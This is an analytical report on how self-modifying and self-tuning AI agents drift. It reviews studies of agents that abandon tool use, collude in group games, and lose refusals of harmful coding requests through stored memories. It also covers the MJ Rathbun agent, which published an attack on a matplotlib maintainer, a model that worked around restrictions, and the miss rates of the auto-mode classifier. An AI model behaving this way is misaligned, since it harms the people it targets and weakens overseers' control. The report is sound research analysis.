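| Error | Largest loss, γ = 0.9 (out of 10) | Largest loss, γ = 0.99 (out of 100) |
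|---|---|---|
| Utility function, any step | 0.2 | 2 |
| Beliefs, any step | 1.7 | 99.5 |
| Optimisation, step 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Optimisation, step 67 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Optimisation, step 918 | 10 | 100 |

A loss that does not grow can still be very large. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a wrong belief may lose almost all the attainable value from the beginning, because it cares about hundreds of future steps and small errors accumulate over them. In one of the paper's constructions, an action has a 2% chance per step of ruining all later utility, while the alternative has no such risk. The agent believes both carry a 1% risk, so it may keep choosing the dangerous action, and would then lose about two thirds of the attainable value.

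A wrong discount factor can do similar damage. At γ = 0.9, the agent gives the first 6.6 steps half of the total weight. It is therefore indifferent between getting full utility only during those steps and getting it only afterwards, forever. If the correct factor is 0.99, the first option is worth 6.4 and the second 93.6, so choosing the first loses about 87 out of a possible 100.

A designer could in principle test an agent at the start to measure the losses from a wrong utility function, and the limit on those losses would not rise later. Similar tests of an imperfect optimiser that can rewrite itself might show an error of 0.01 but give no useful limit on its losses a thousand steps later.

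### How much weight the worst case deserves

Tětek and colleagues say that their results do not mean every such agent will perform this badly. The construction requires every policy to act perfectly until a certain date and uselessly from then on. If the same agent instead lost a steady 0.001 per step, its discounted loss would stay at 0.01 from the start.

Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, and that no operator can correct it. Everitt and colleagues make the same assumption about the agent's abilities, but it strengthens their result, because an agent that would refrain from harmful changes when able to make any change would also refrain with fewer options. In the later paper, the assumption makes the bad case easier to construct. The upper bound still holds for an agent with limited abilities, but such an agent may be unable to reach it.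 Tětek and colleagues suspect that an agent in a complex environment could overcome such limits given enough time, and they call for further work to check this.

In slides from 2021, Tětek and colleagues attribute the problem to exponential discounting. If an agent counted every step equally up to a fixed end date, a later loss would count in full from the start, and by the same argument it could be at most ε. But an agent without an end date needs some way to keep its total utility finite.

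Other forms of discounting bring back the problem of changing goals. Suppose an agent gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 to today, tomorrow and the day after. Today it values tomorrow 1.25 times as much as the day after, but when tomorrow comes, it will value that day twice as much as the next. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* argues that such an agent could rewrite its utility function to make its future self keep to today's weights.

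### Requiring evidence before each change

In a later paper, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider agents that have to judge their modifications from limited data. They prove that a series of changes can eventually make a learnable task unlearnable, even if each change raises the agent's immediate utility. In one of their examples, a classifier separates two classes with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever doing so increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, even random ones, on 20 different points, so a perfect fit would be no evidence of how well the classifier handles new cases.

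Under the assumptions of Wang and colleagues, the agent is guaranteed to remain able to learn only if a single fixed limit applies to the complexity of every model it could reach. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps complexity below a cap, which works like projection in flight control.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address changes that only seem to be improvements. A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Their version replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The k-th test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most

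δ/[k(k + 1)].

These probabilities add up to δ, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ, however many changes the agent proposes. However, later changes need more evidence. With δ = 0.05, their formula shows that about 8,100 test cases are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a five-point improvement on the first test, and about 18,200 are enough on the hundredth. In 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, an agent that accepted changes after only a small screening test accepted at least one that brought no real improvement.

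A less strict approach limits the share of accepted changes that make performance worse. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested it on software agents built around language models. When the agents accepted any change that raised their validation score, this share averaged 45.59%. With the new approach, it averaged 2.78%.

The guarantee for statistical Gödel machines requires a fixed objective and a test that the agent cannot rewrite or bypass. An agent that could edit the test could make every change pass, much as the hedonistic chess player made every position perfect. The objective must also measure what the designer wants. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), finds that studies of systems that revise their own methods of improvement focus more on gains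 in ability than on whether safety constraints survive and operators can still intervene. Language models in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) kept their stated values while editing themselves, but this does not guarantee that their behaviour stays aligned.

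## Language-model agents that learn from their own records and edit their own instructions

A language-model agent can change its behaviour even though its weights stay fixed. What the model does next depends on its weights and on its prompt, the text it reads before it answers. The program that runs the agent assembles a new prompt for each task and can include notes on earlier tasks:

next prompt = standing instructions + record so far + new task

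new record = old record + (decision, outcome).

In this kind of self-tuning loop, the agent's record acts as the setting. If the record shows that skipping a step earned more reward, the agent becomes more likely to skip it. Some agents keep raw results. Others write rules for themselves, such as "check the file path before deleting anything", or edit their instruction file.

An edit to text has no step size, unlike a change to a numerical setting. Nobody can say in advance how much one sentence in a prompt will change an agent's behavior, and a sentence worded as a general lesson can affect many kinds of task. The averaging argument requires each outcome to move the setting only slightly, so it may not apply to these agents.

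However, an operator can easily undo such changes by deleting the record, whereas an entropy collapse in a model's weights is hard to reverse.

In the following experiments, researchers measured what the agents did, such as how often they used a tool or refused a harmful request. The agents had no numeric setting for autonomy or risk tolerance to adjust.

### Easy problems that discourage the use of a tool

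In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents mathematics and science problems that they could solve either by writing and running Python code or by reasoning without code. Agents lost 0.7 units for using code and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned them 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one.

If the agent can solve an easy problem with or without the tool, skipping the tool raises its net reward from 0.5 to 1.0. On a hard problem, using the tool increases the expected net reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. So the best policy is to use the tool selectively.

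The easy problems were about 1,800 school arithmetic questions that the base model solved reliably. The 157 hard ones came from mathematics competitions and other advanced question sets. Han and colleagues tested four models:

- Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, served as the base model.
- A second version had further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. The preferred responses used the tool, and the rejected ones were wrong answers.
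- A third version had further training with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for using the tool.
- GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, had no extra training.

Each agent solved zero to five easy problems and then a hard one. Before each problem after the first, it summarised its past results, and the prompt required it to draw at least one usable lesson from them. The prompt also advised using the tool whenever a problem was complex or the agent was unsure.

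| Result on hard problems | Base | DPO | GRPO | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use after no easy problems | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| Tool use after 1 | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| Tool use after 2 | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% | 45.2% |
| Tool use after 3 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% | 45.9% |
| Tool use after 4 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 49.7% |
| Tool use after 5 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% | 47.1% |
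| Accuracy after no easy problems | 54.8% | 62.4% | 59.2% | 32.5% |
| Accuracy after 5 | 50.3% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 25.5% |

All four models used the tool less after five easy problems than after none. The GRPO model's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points (22 of 157 problems), which is more than chance would usually produce. The base model solved seven fewer problems, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped to 19.7% after two easy problems and then partly recovered.

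Han and colleagues emphasise that the two trained models started above the base model and ended below it. But the DPO model finished only two problems behind the base model and the GRPO model eight behind, so the final ranking is uncertain. It is clearer that extra training in tool use did not preserve the habit.

Whether the agents were wrong to drop the tool depends on what they knew about the rewards. The share of problems on which the GRPO model used the tool fell by 40 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 14. If all of that loss came from not using the tool, each skipped use lowered the chance of success by about 35 points on average. With a reward of 5.0 for a correct answer, the agent gave up an expected 1.75 units to save 0.5. But in the paper's sample prompt, the reward for a correct answer is only 1.2, even though the problem is a hard geometry one. With that reward, the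 expected loss would be 0.42 units, which is less than the 0.5 saved, so skipping the tool would be the better choice.

If the tested agents had the same prompt, some of what Han and colleagues count as a loss of alignment may have been a reasonable response to the stated reward. The easy problems would still have caused the change, because the reward in the prompt was the same no matter how many of them came first.

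### Whether tool use was converging

Han and colleagues write that initially aligned models were "converging toward unaligned states". In mathematics, converging usually means approaching a fixed value and staying near it. The GRPO model's tool use fell by 15.9, 8.9, 5.7, 4.5 and 5.1 points after successive easy problems. Those figures are equally consistent with tool use levelling off at 10% and with it stopping altogether. The DPO model's tool use fell by almost 9 points at the last step, so it had not settled either.

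The four models also ended at different rates of tool use, from 17% to 47%. Only GPT-4.1-mini appears to have settled, at a moderate rate between 45% and 50%.

The decline in the table looks more like steady learning from a one-sided record than a sudden tipping point. The paper's text places the sharpest drop between the second and third easy problems. In the table, however, the GRPO model's largest drop came after the first easy problem, and the largest drops for the other two Qwen models came between the first and the second.

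The experiment deliberately put the hard problem last, so no agent's record showed what happened when it skipped the tool on a hard problem. An agent in regular use would record that failure and might return to the tool. The experiment therefore measures how strongly success on easy problems reduces tool use, without the failures that could increase it again.

To test for convergence, researchers could give agents a mix of easy and hard problems over hundreds of rounds, starting some with records that favour the tool and others with records that discourage it. If both groups ended at the same rate of tool use, that rate would be a stable fixed point. If their rates stayed different, the outcome would depend on early experience. The same design would work for an explicit setting, such as an autonomy value that the agent rewrites after each round.

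### Early success and failure in a group

Han and colleagues found clearer signs of instability when agents could see each other's results. In each game, eight agents using the model Qwen3-8B decided at the same time whether to collude. If at least t of them did, collusion multiplied their capital by 1.2. If fewer did, those who had tried lost 20% of their capital and the others kept what they had. After each of three rounds, every agent saw all the choices and the result.

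Some groups used versions of the model that Han and colleagues had trained not to collude. With a threshold of four, the starting rate of collusion was 76.8% for the original model, 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. These percentages match 43, 32 and 20 choices out of 56, which would be the total if one group of eight played each of the seven games that Han and colleagues designed.

At thresholds of two and four, collusion then rose from round to round, even in the trained groups. At six and eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to nearly zero by the third round. This resembles the autonomy example with an unstable middle point.

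Training lowers the odds of the first success. If agents choose independently at the starting rates, a group of eight reaches a threshold of four about 98% of the time with the original model, 78% after DPO and 31% after GRPO. In one GRPO group the paper follows in detail, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Several initially cautious agents cited the first round's result when they switched to colluding.

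This explanation rests mainly on the contrast between thresholds and on that one group. A more direct test would run many groups at the same threshold and compare those that happened to succeed in the first round with those that failed. Han and colleagues also varied the size of the rewards and found that it mattered less than the threshold. At a threshold of six, collusion among the original models grew only when a success multiplied capital by 1.8 instead of 1.2 or 1.4.

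"Collusion" may also overstate what the agents did. In the sample prompt, they decide whether to invest in a shared public pool, and a success increases everyone's capital, even that of agents who kept their money. Under those rules, the eighth agent gained nothing by joining the other seven, so imitation explains its choice better than self-interest does.

In another test, Han and colleagues had eight agents bargain for six rounds over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. Some were assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. The number of agents whose proposals did not move in their assigned direction rose over the rounds for the base model and GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low for a model trained with DPO to follow its role. Learned behaviour can therefore last through several rounds of contrary feedback, at least in some tasks.

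### Memories that weaken refusals

An agent's record can also change how it behaves on tasks the record does not cover. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on real software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful programs. The agent had refused 99.4% of these requests before it had any stored strategies, but refused only 54.4% with them in its prompt.

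The comparison doesn't show which part of the added text caused the change. The strategies may have encouraged the agent to finish every task, or a prompt full of ordinary coding advice may have made the harmful requests look routine. Either way, nothing in the loop helped preserve refusals, because fixing bugs never required the agent to refuse.

A second experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings.

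The rating measured the customer's satisfaction but not the company's loss, so a costly mistake entered the record as a success. Under the up-and-down rule, one such error would have raised the setting by one small step. In this case, one entry seems to have changed the agent's answers to several later questions. With only ten questions per check, though, each changed answer moves the measured rate by ten percentage points.

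Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, a shortcut had received good feedback in the past but was wrong for the new case. A medical agent that had received good feedback for reassurance suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The unsafe rate averaged 71.8% across seven models with the histories and was zero for every model without them. Because the researchers chose the histories to be misleading, the result shows how easily a bad record can mislead an agent, but not how often agents will produce such records themselves.

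### Selecting workflows by performance

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues changed the agent's workflow, the sequence of model calls that produces an answer, instead of its memory. They started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and let an optimiser called AFlow revise the workflow 20 times, using scores on ordinary programming problems. The best version generated three answers independently and chose among them. It refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%.

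Making three attempts and picking any that isn't a refusal may explain most of this fall. If each attempt has a 0.363 probability of being a refusal and the attempts are independent, the probability that all three are refusals is 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Repeated attempts at the same request are probably similar, which would raise the refusal rate above 4.8%, so the close match may be partly luck. Shao and colleagues did observe the final step select a detailed harmful program over a harmless imitation of one.

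They tried to fix both kinds of agent by changing the prompt. For the agents with memories, they added a reminder that past experiences were only references and that the agent must decide for itself. In the final step of the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety.

| System and measure | Before | After | After, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: refuses harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
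| Coding agent with memory: carries out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Seven models with misleading histories: unsafe response | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Optimised workflow: refuses harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: carries out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The added instructions helped in every case, but none of the systems returned to its original level. In the coding agent, the reminder restored about a quarter of the lost refusals.

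### Testing a self-written rule before keeping it

Another approach is to let the agent write any rule but control which rules last. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this. When an agent's scores stall or drop, the program alerts the agent, which inspects what went wrong and proposes a rule. The rule takes effect provisionally while the program tests it. The agent cannot edit the test, the scores or the stored cases.

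The main test replays up to three earlier failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases, which are sessions that scored well on at least one measure. The program runs each case again with the new rule in force and compares the new scores, between 0 and 1, with the old ones. It keeps the rule only if

- the targeted score rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed cases, and
- no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

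Suppose an agent deleted the wrong file and now proposes a rule to check the path before any deletion. The program keeps the rule if it raises the targeted score by 0.30 and harms nothing else, but discards it if the extra checking makes the agent run out of time on a protected task.

Tayebati and colleagues tested the program with four recent commercial models on sets of tasks that involved using apps, working at a command line and serving customers. After replay, the program accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 had improved the failure that prompted them but lowered a score in a protected case. If the program had checked only the original failure, it would therefore have accepted 631 rules, a third of them with detected side effects. The true share could be higher, because each test covered at most two protected cases.

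It could also be lower, because a language-model agent's score varies between attempts at the same case. The test cases were chosen by their first results, so on a second attempt the failed cases will tend to score higher and the protected cases, which had gone well, will tend to score lower, even if the rule has no effect.

As an extreme example, suppose every case succeeds or fails at random with equal chance. A useless rule then has a 7/8 chance of seeming to fix at least one of three failures and a 3/4 chance of seeming to damage at least one of two successes. About 66% of the time, it would seem to do both, as in the 211 rejections. If a replay reverses the original result only 10% of the time, that figure drops to 5%.

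Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays agree, so the number of false alarms among the 211 is unknown. Replaying the same cases without a new rule would give an estimate.

### How weak rules can still get through

Some tasks cannot be replayed without rebuilding the whole working environment. For these, the program monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure disappears or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. If there is no earlier record, the program treats the earlier failure rate as 100%, so the rule passes if the failure is absent from even one of the three sessions. A useless rule therefore has a 49% chance of passing if the failure really occurs in 80% of sessions, and an 88% chance if it occurs in half of them.

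This weaker test also has no protected cases, so it cannot detect side effects. It was the only test available for the command-line tasks, where the program accepted all 70 proposed rules. In the airline part of the customer-service tests, the program miscounted turns, which cut many replays short.

Rules that pass individually may also do harm together. With one model on the app tasks, the agent with self-written rules began slightly ahead of an unmodified agent and ended slightly behind it:

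| Quarter of the run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | +0.017 | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.016 |

Over the same period, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last, and the input text per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the unmodified agent. The rules may have conflicted, or the agent may have given each one less attention as their number grew.

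Tayebati and colleagues could examine changes over time in five runs, including this one, and three of the five trended upward. By chance alone, at least one of five runs would show a decline this consistent about a tenth of the time, so the evidence for harmful accumulation is only suggestive.

As a further safeguard, the program replays all stored cases with every active rule in force and compares the new scores with the originals, so small losses on a stored case cannot add up past the 0.05 margin unnoticed. But the check missed this decline, which was smaller than the margin, spread over many tasks and partly outside the stored cases. The decline resembles the theoretical problem of self-modifying agents whose early tests look good while later losses grow, although here the loss was small and the operator could still remove the rules.

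Agents with the program scored higher on average than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the largest comparison, which had 166 tasks, the average score was 0.723 with the program and 0.701 without it. These results do not establish how much the admission test contributed, because Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that accepted every rule immediately. The alerts or the rules themselves might have produced the improvement without any testing.

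The program also raised total cost to 1.72 times that of the unmodified agents, and runs took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. Its scores came partly from other language models acting as judges, which made mistakes. In 14% of the explanations sampled during development, the judges treated the agent's use of the program's diagnostic tools as a failure. An agent that relied on such scores would write rules against failures that had not occurred. Clearer instructions to the judges reduced this error rate to 0.17%.

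### The MJ Rathbun incident

Some agents can edit their own instructions without any test of the edits. One of them, MJ Rathbun, may have done so before it publicly attacked a software developer. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer for long periods with little supervision. Willison (2026) describes how the agent offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined the change, the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the incident to 11 February 2026.

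In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public records. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the roughly 1,100-word attack on him eight hours in. Shambaugh regards this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own, though its operator could have sent it an instruction at any time.

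The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. By this account, the operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator usually answered its messages in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they told the agent only to "act more professional" after the criticism began.

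The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, and to support free speech. It also tells the agent, in cruder words, not to be cruel, and contains nothing about attacking people who reject the agent's code. The last lines invite the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and ask it to tell the user about any change. OpenClaw's default version also tells agents to modify the file.

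For a self-tuning loop, it matters who wrote the combative lines. According to Shambaugh, the operator does not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" first appeared or changed. The operator may have written them and forgotten, the agent may have added them, or the agent may have rewritten something the operator had supplied.

The wording gives only weak clues about who wrote each line. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", and the opening has "Your" for "You're". Shambaugh thinks these lines sound human, while many others resemble the writing of a language model. The operator cannot explain where the free-speech line came from, and it is also among the lines that look most human. The agent's own account does not help, since it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

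Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. He does not split the 75% by whether the operator made the file combative or the agent did so through its edits. He thinks it most likely that the operator supplied several lines, the agent made some changes and nobody watched closely.

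These estimates come from one person, who was the target of the attack. They also rely partly on an anonymous operator who has reason to play down their role and could have invented the file. Shambaugh lists both problems himself.

If the agent did edit its personality to be more combative, it may not have been learning from outcomes. Shambaugh describes this possibility as a random walk influenced by the starting text and by what the agent read, which included posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked for the history of the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. The operator published only one version, which does not show the order of the edits or what prompted them.

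## Permission settings in deployed coding agents

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people rather than the agent change the autonomy setting. Users choose how often the agent must ask for permission, and Anthropic chooses the default. Both can change their choices based on how the agent has performed, so there is still a feedback loop, but nobody has written down its update rule.

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before these steps by default. A user could stop the requests for one kind of command by writing an allow-rule, or stop them all by turning on full auto-approval.

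### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could not read the sessions for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

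Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad step at the prompt, while those who let the agent run have to watch and step in.

Longer turns could produce the same increase even if users were no more attentive. If users interrupt at a constant rate per minute, turns 1.8 times as long would raise the interrupted share from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives this explanation some support. In typical sessions, a novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. Claude rated expertise by knowledge of the task, which is only loosely related to experience with the tool. But if experienced users also get longer runs, they could interrupt more turns while checking each action less.

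Users do not always interrupt an agent to correct it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

The auto-approval figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged nearly five a day. These users probably differed from the average new user from the start.

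An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always use full auto-approval, the other 800 never do, and nobody ever changes. If 120 of the first group and 180 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share using auto-approval rises from 20% at the start to 40% among those who remain.

The default setting may also explain some of the rise. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so users who wanted more autonomy from the first day still had to find the option. Anthropic mentions this and adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

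The expertise study addresses some of these problems by controlling for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, and the difference in actions per prompt remains. But it covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so it mostly compares different people.

Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether experience changes behaviour. They would also need to know what happened just before each change of setting to find out whether users respond to outcomes, for example by returning to manual approval after the agent deletes the wrong file. Neither study reports what happened before these changes.

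The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits a loop in which users give the agent more autonomy as it succeeds more often, but a better agent would need less help even if its users trusted it no more than before.

### Longer runs and more questions

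The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and infers from this that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. The figure declined somewhat after mid-January. But the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have brought narrower tasks, so the decline does not show that individual users had become more cautious. For the same reasons, the curve does not show where the figure would settle.

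The agent limits its own autonomy when it stops to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. These questions can keep a person involved even when the permission setting requires no approval, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

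### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains the mechanism. Fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder and harmless steps such as reading a file. A second language model evaluates all other actions. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

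In tests at that stage, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems.

The case for making auto mode the default rests on a comparison with how users actually review permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the organisers replaced the text of one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six commands that auto mode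 let through.

They also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly get through more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so real developers might look harder at a command that could erase their work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and developers who caught three times as many would still miss most of them.

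Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic does not say how often sessions in each mode were flagged, so these figures don't show which mode had more serious harm across all sessions. If auto-mode sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode. Users may also have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference.

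Outside companies ran two more tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so this test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds.

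Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change because it sells access to the models and gains when customers give them more work. In the announcement, it promotes longer unattended runs, names four corporate customers, and contrasts auto mode with a rival product from OpenAI. It also claims that auto-mode users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although productive teams may have been quicker to adopt auto mode. Anthropic has stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's computation, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone there works in auto mode.

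### What a 97% approval rate can tell a vendor

A careful reviewer and a careless one can have nearly the same approval rate when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and two reviewers each refuse 2.9% of the safe requests because they want something done differently. The first refuses every dangerous request, and the second refuses only 13.6% of them, the same share as the testers did. Their approval rates are 97.0% and 97.1%.

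An automatic rule that counted approvals as successes would treat these two reviewers almost identically. If it used the steps from the autonomy example, raising the setting by 0.01 after a success and lowering it by 0.04 after a failure, the setting would rise from 0.5 to its upper limit in about 59 requests on average with either reviewer. The rule would record harmful actions that the second reviewer approved as successes, like the unrecorded failures in that example.

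Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine. If so, users may be right to approve nearly all of them, and there is good reason for the agent to ask less often about routine commands. How much freedom it should have with the rest depends on how much damage the rare bad action can do and whether anyone can reverse it.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests, which Anthropic sees as a sign of inattention. People may well read plans more carefully, but a plan can also differ from what the user had in mind in more ways, so the two rates would differ even if people read both with equal care. The tester experiment is stronger evidence of inattention because the organisers knew which command was dangerous.

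Many users had already moved away from manual approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Under the new default, users who used to approve each action are no longer asked about most of them. A classifier checks those actions instead, so the agent's autonomy rises almost to its limit. Users who skipped all checks gain a check if they accept the change. Auto mode also ignores allow-rules broad enough to let any program run.

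### OpenAI pauses a model and restores access

Companies sometimes reduce an agent's autonomy after bad outcomes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's evaluations had missed, including working around restrictions, so the company paused access to it.

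It then built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to keep following instructions over long runs, and gave users more control. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run, because a series of steps can be harmful even when each looks acceptable on its own. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

A paused model produces no new usage records, so waiting would not have shown whether it was safe to resume. OpenAI instead replayed a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, and OpenAI gives no catch rate, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

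OpenAI restored limited access. The first safeguards were deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned them to interrupt less. This sudden drop and gradual return resembles an update rule with a large step down and small steps up. However, OpenAI has not named a rate of failures or interruptions at which the tuning should stop, which a target-rate rule would require.

### Autonomy that an agent earns and can lose

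Other groups have proposed written rules for these decisions. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent starts by only observing, then writes drafts in isolation, then proposes work for a person to approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

Let ρ be the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. For each promotion after the first, the scheme requires that

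ρ(now) < ρ(three batches ago), ρ(now) ≤ τ, and a person authorises the change,

where τ is a ceiling set in advance. If the organisation has a reliable automatic measure of quality, the batch must pass that too. Demotion needs no authorisation. It happens automatically when corrections exceed a separate limit or the agent meets cases too unlike those it knows.

Read literally, the first condition excludes any agent that has never needed a correction, because the agent cannot improve on zero corrections.

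Promotion also depends on how carefully the reviewer checks, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge. In the example below, the share of the agent's outputs that contain errors stays at a fifth, while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%. Those two catch rates are the early and late figures from Anthropic's testers, and the values in between are invented.

| Batch | Outputs with errors | Errors caught | Recorded corrections |
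|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |

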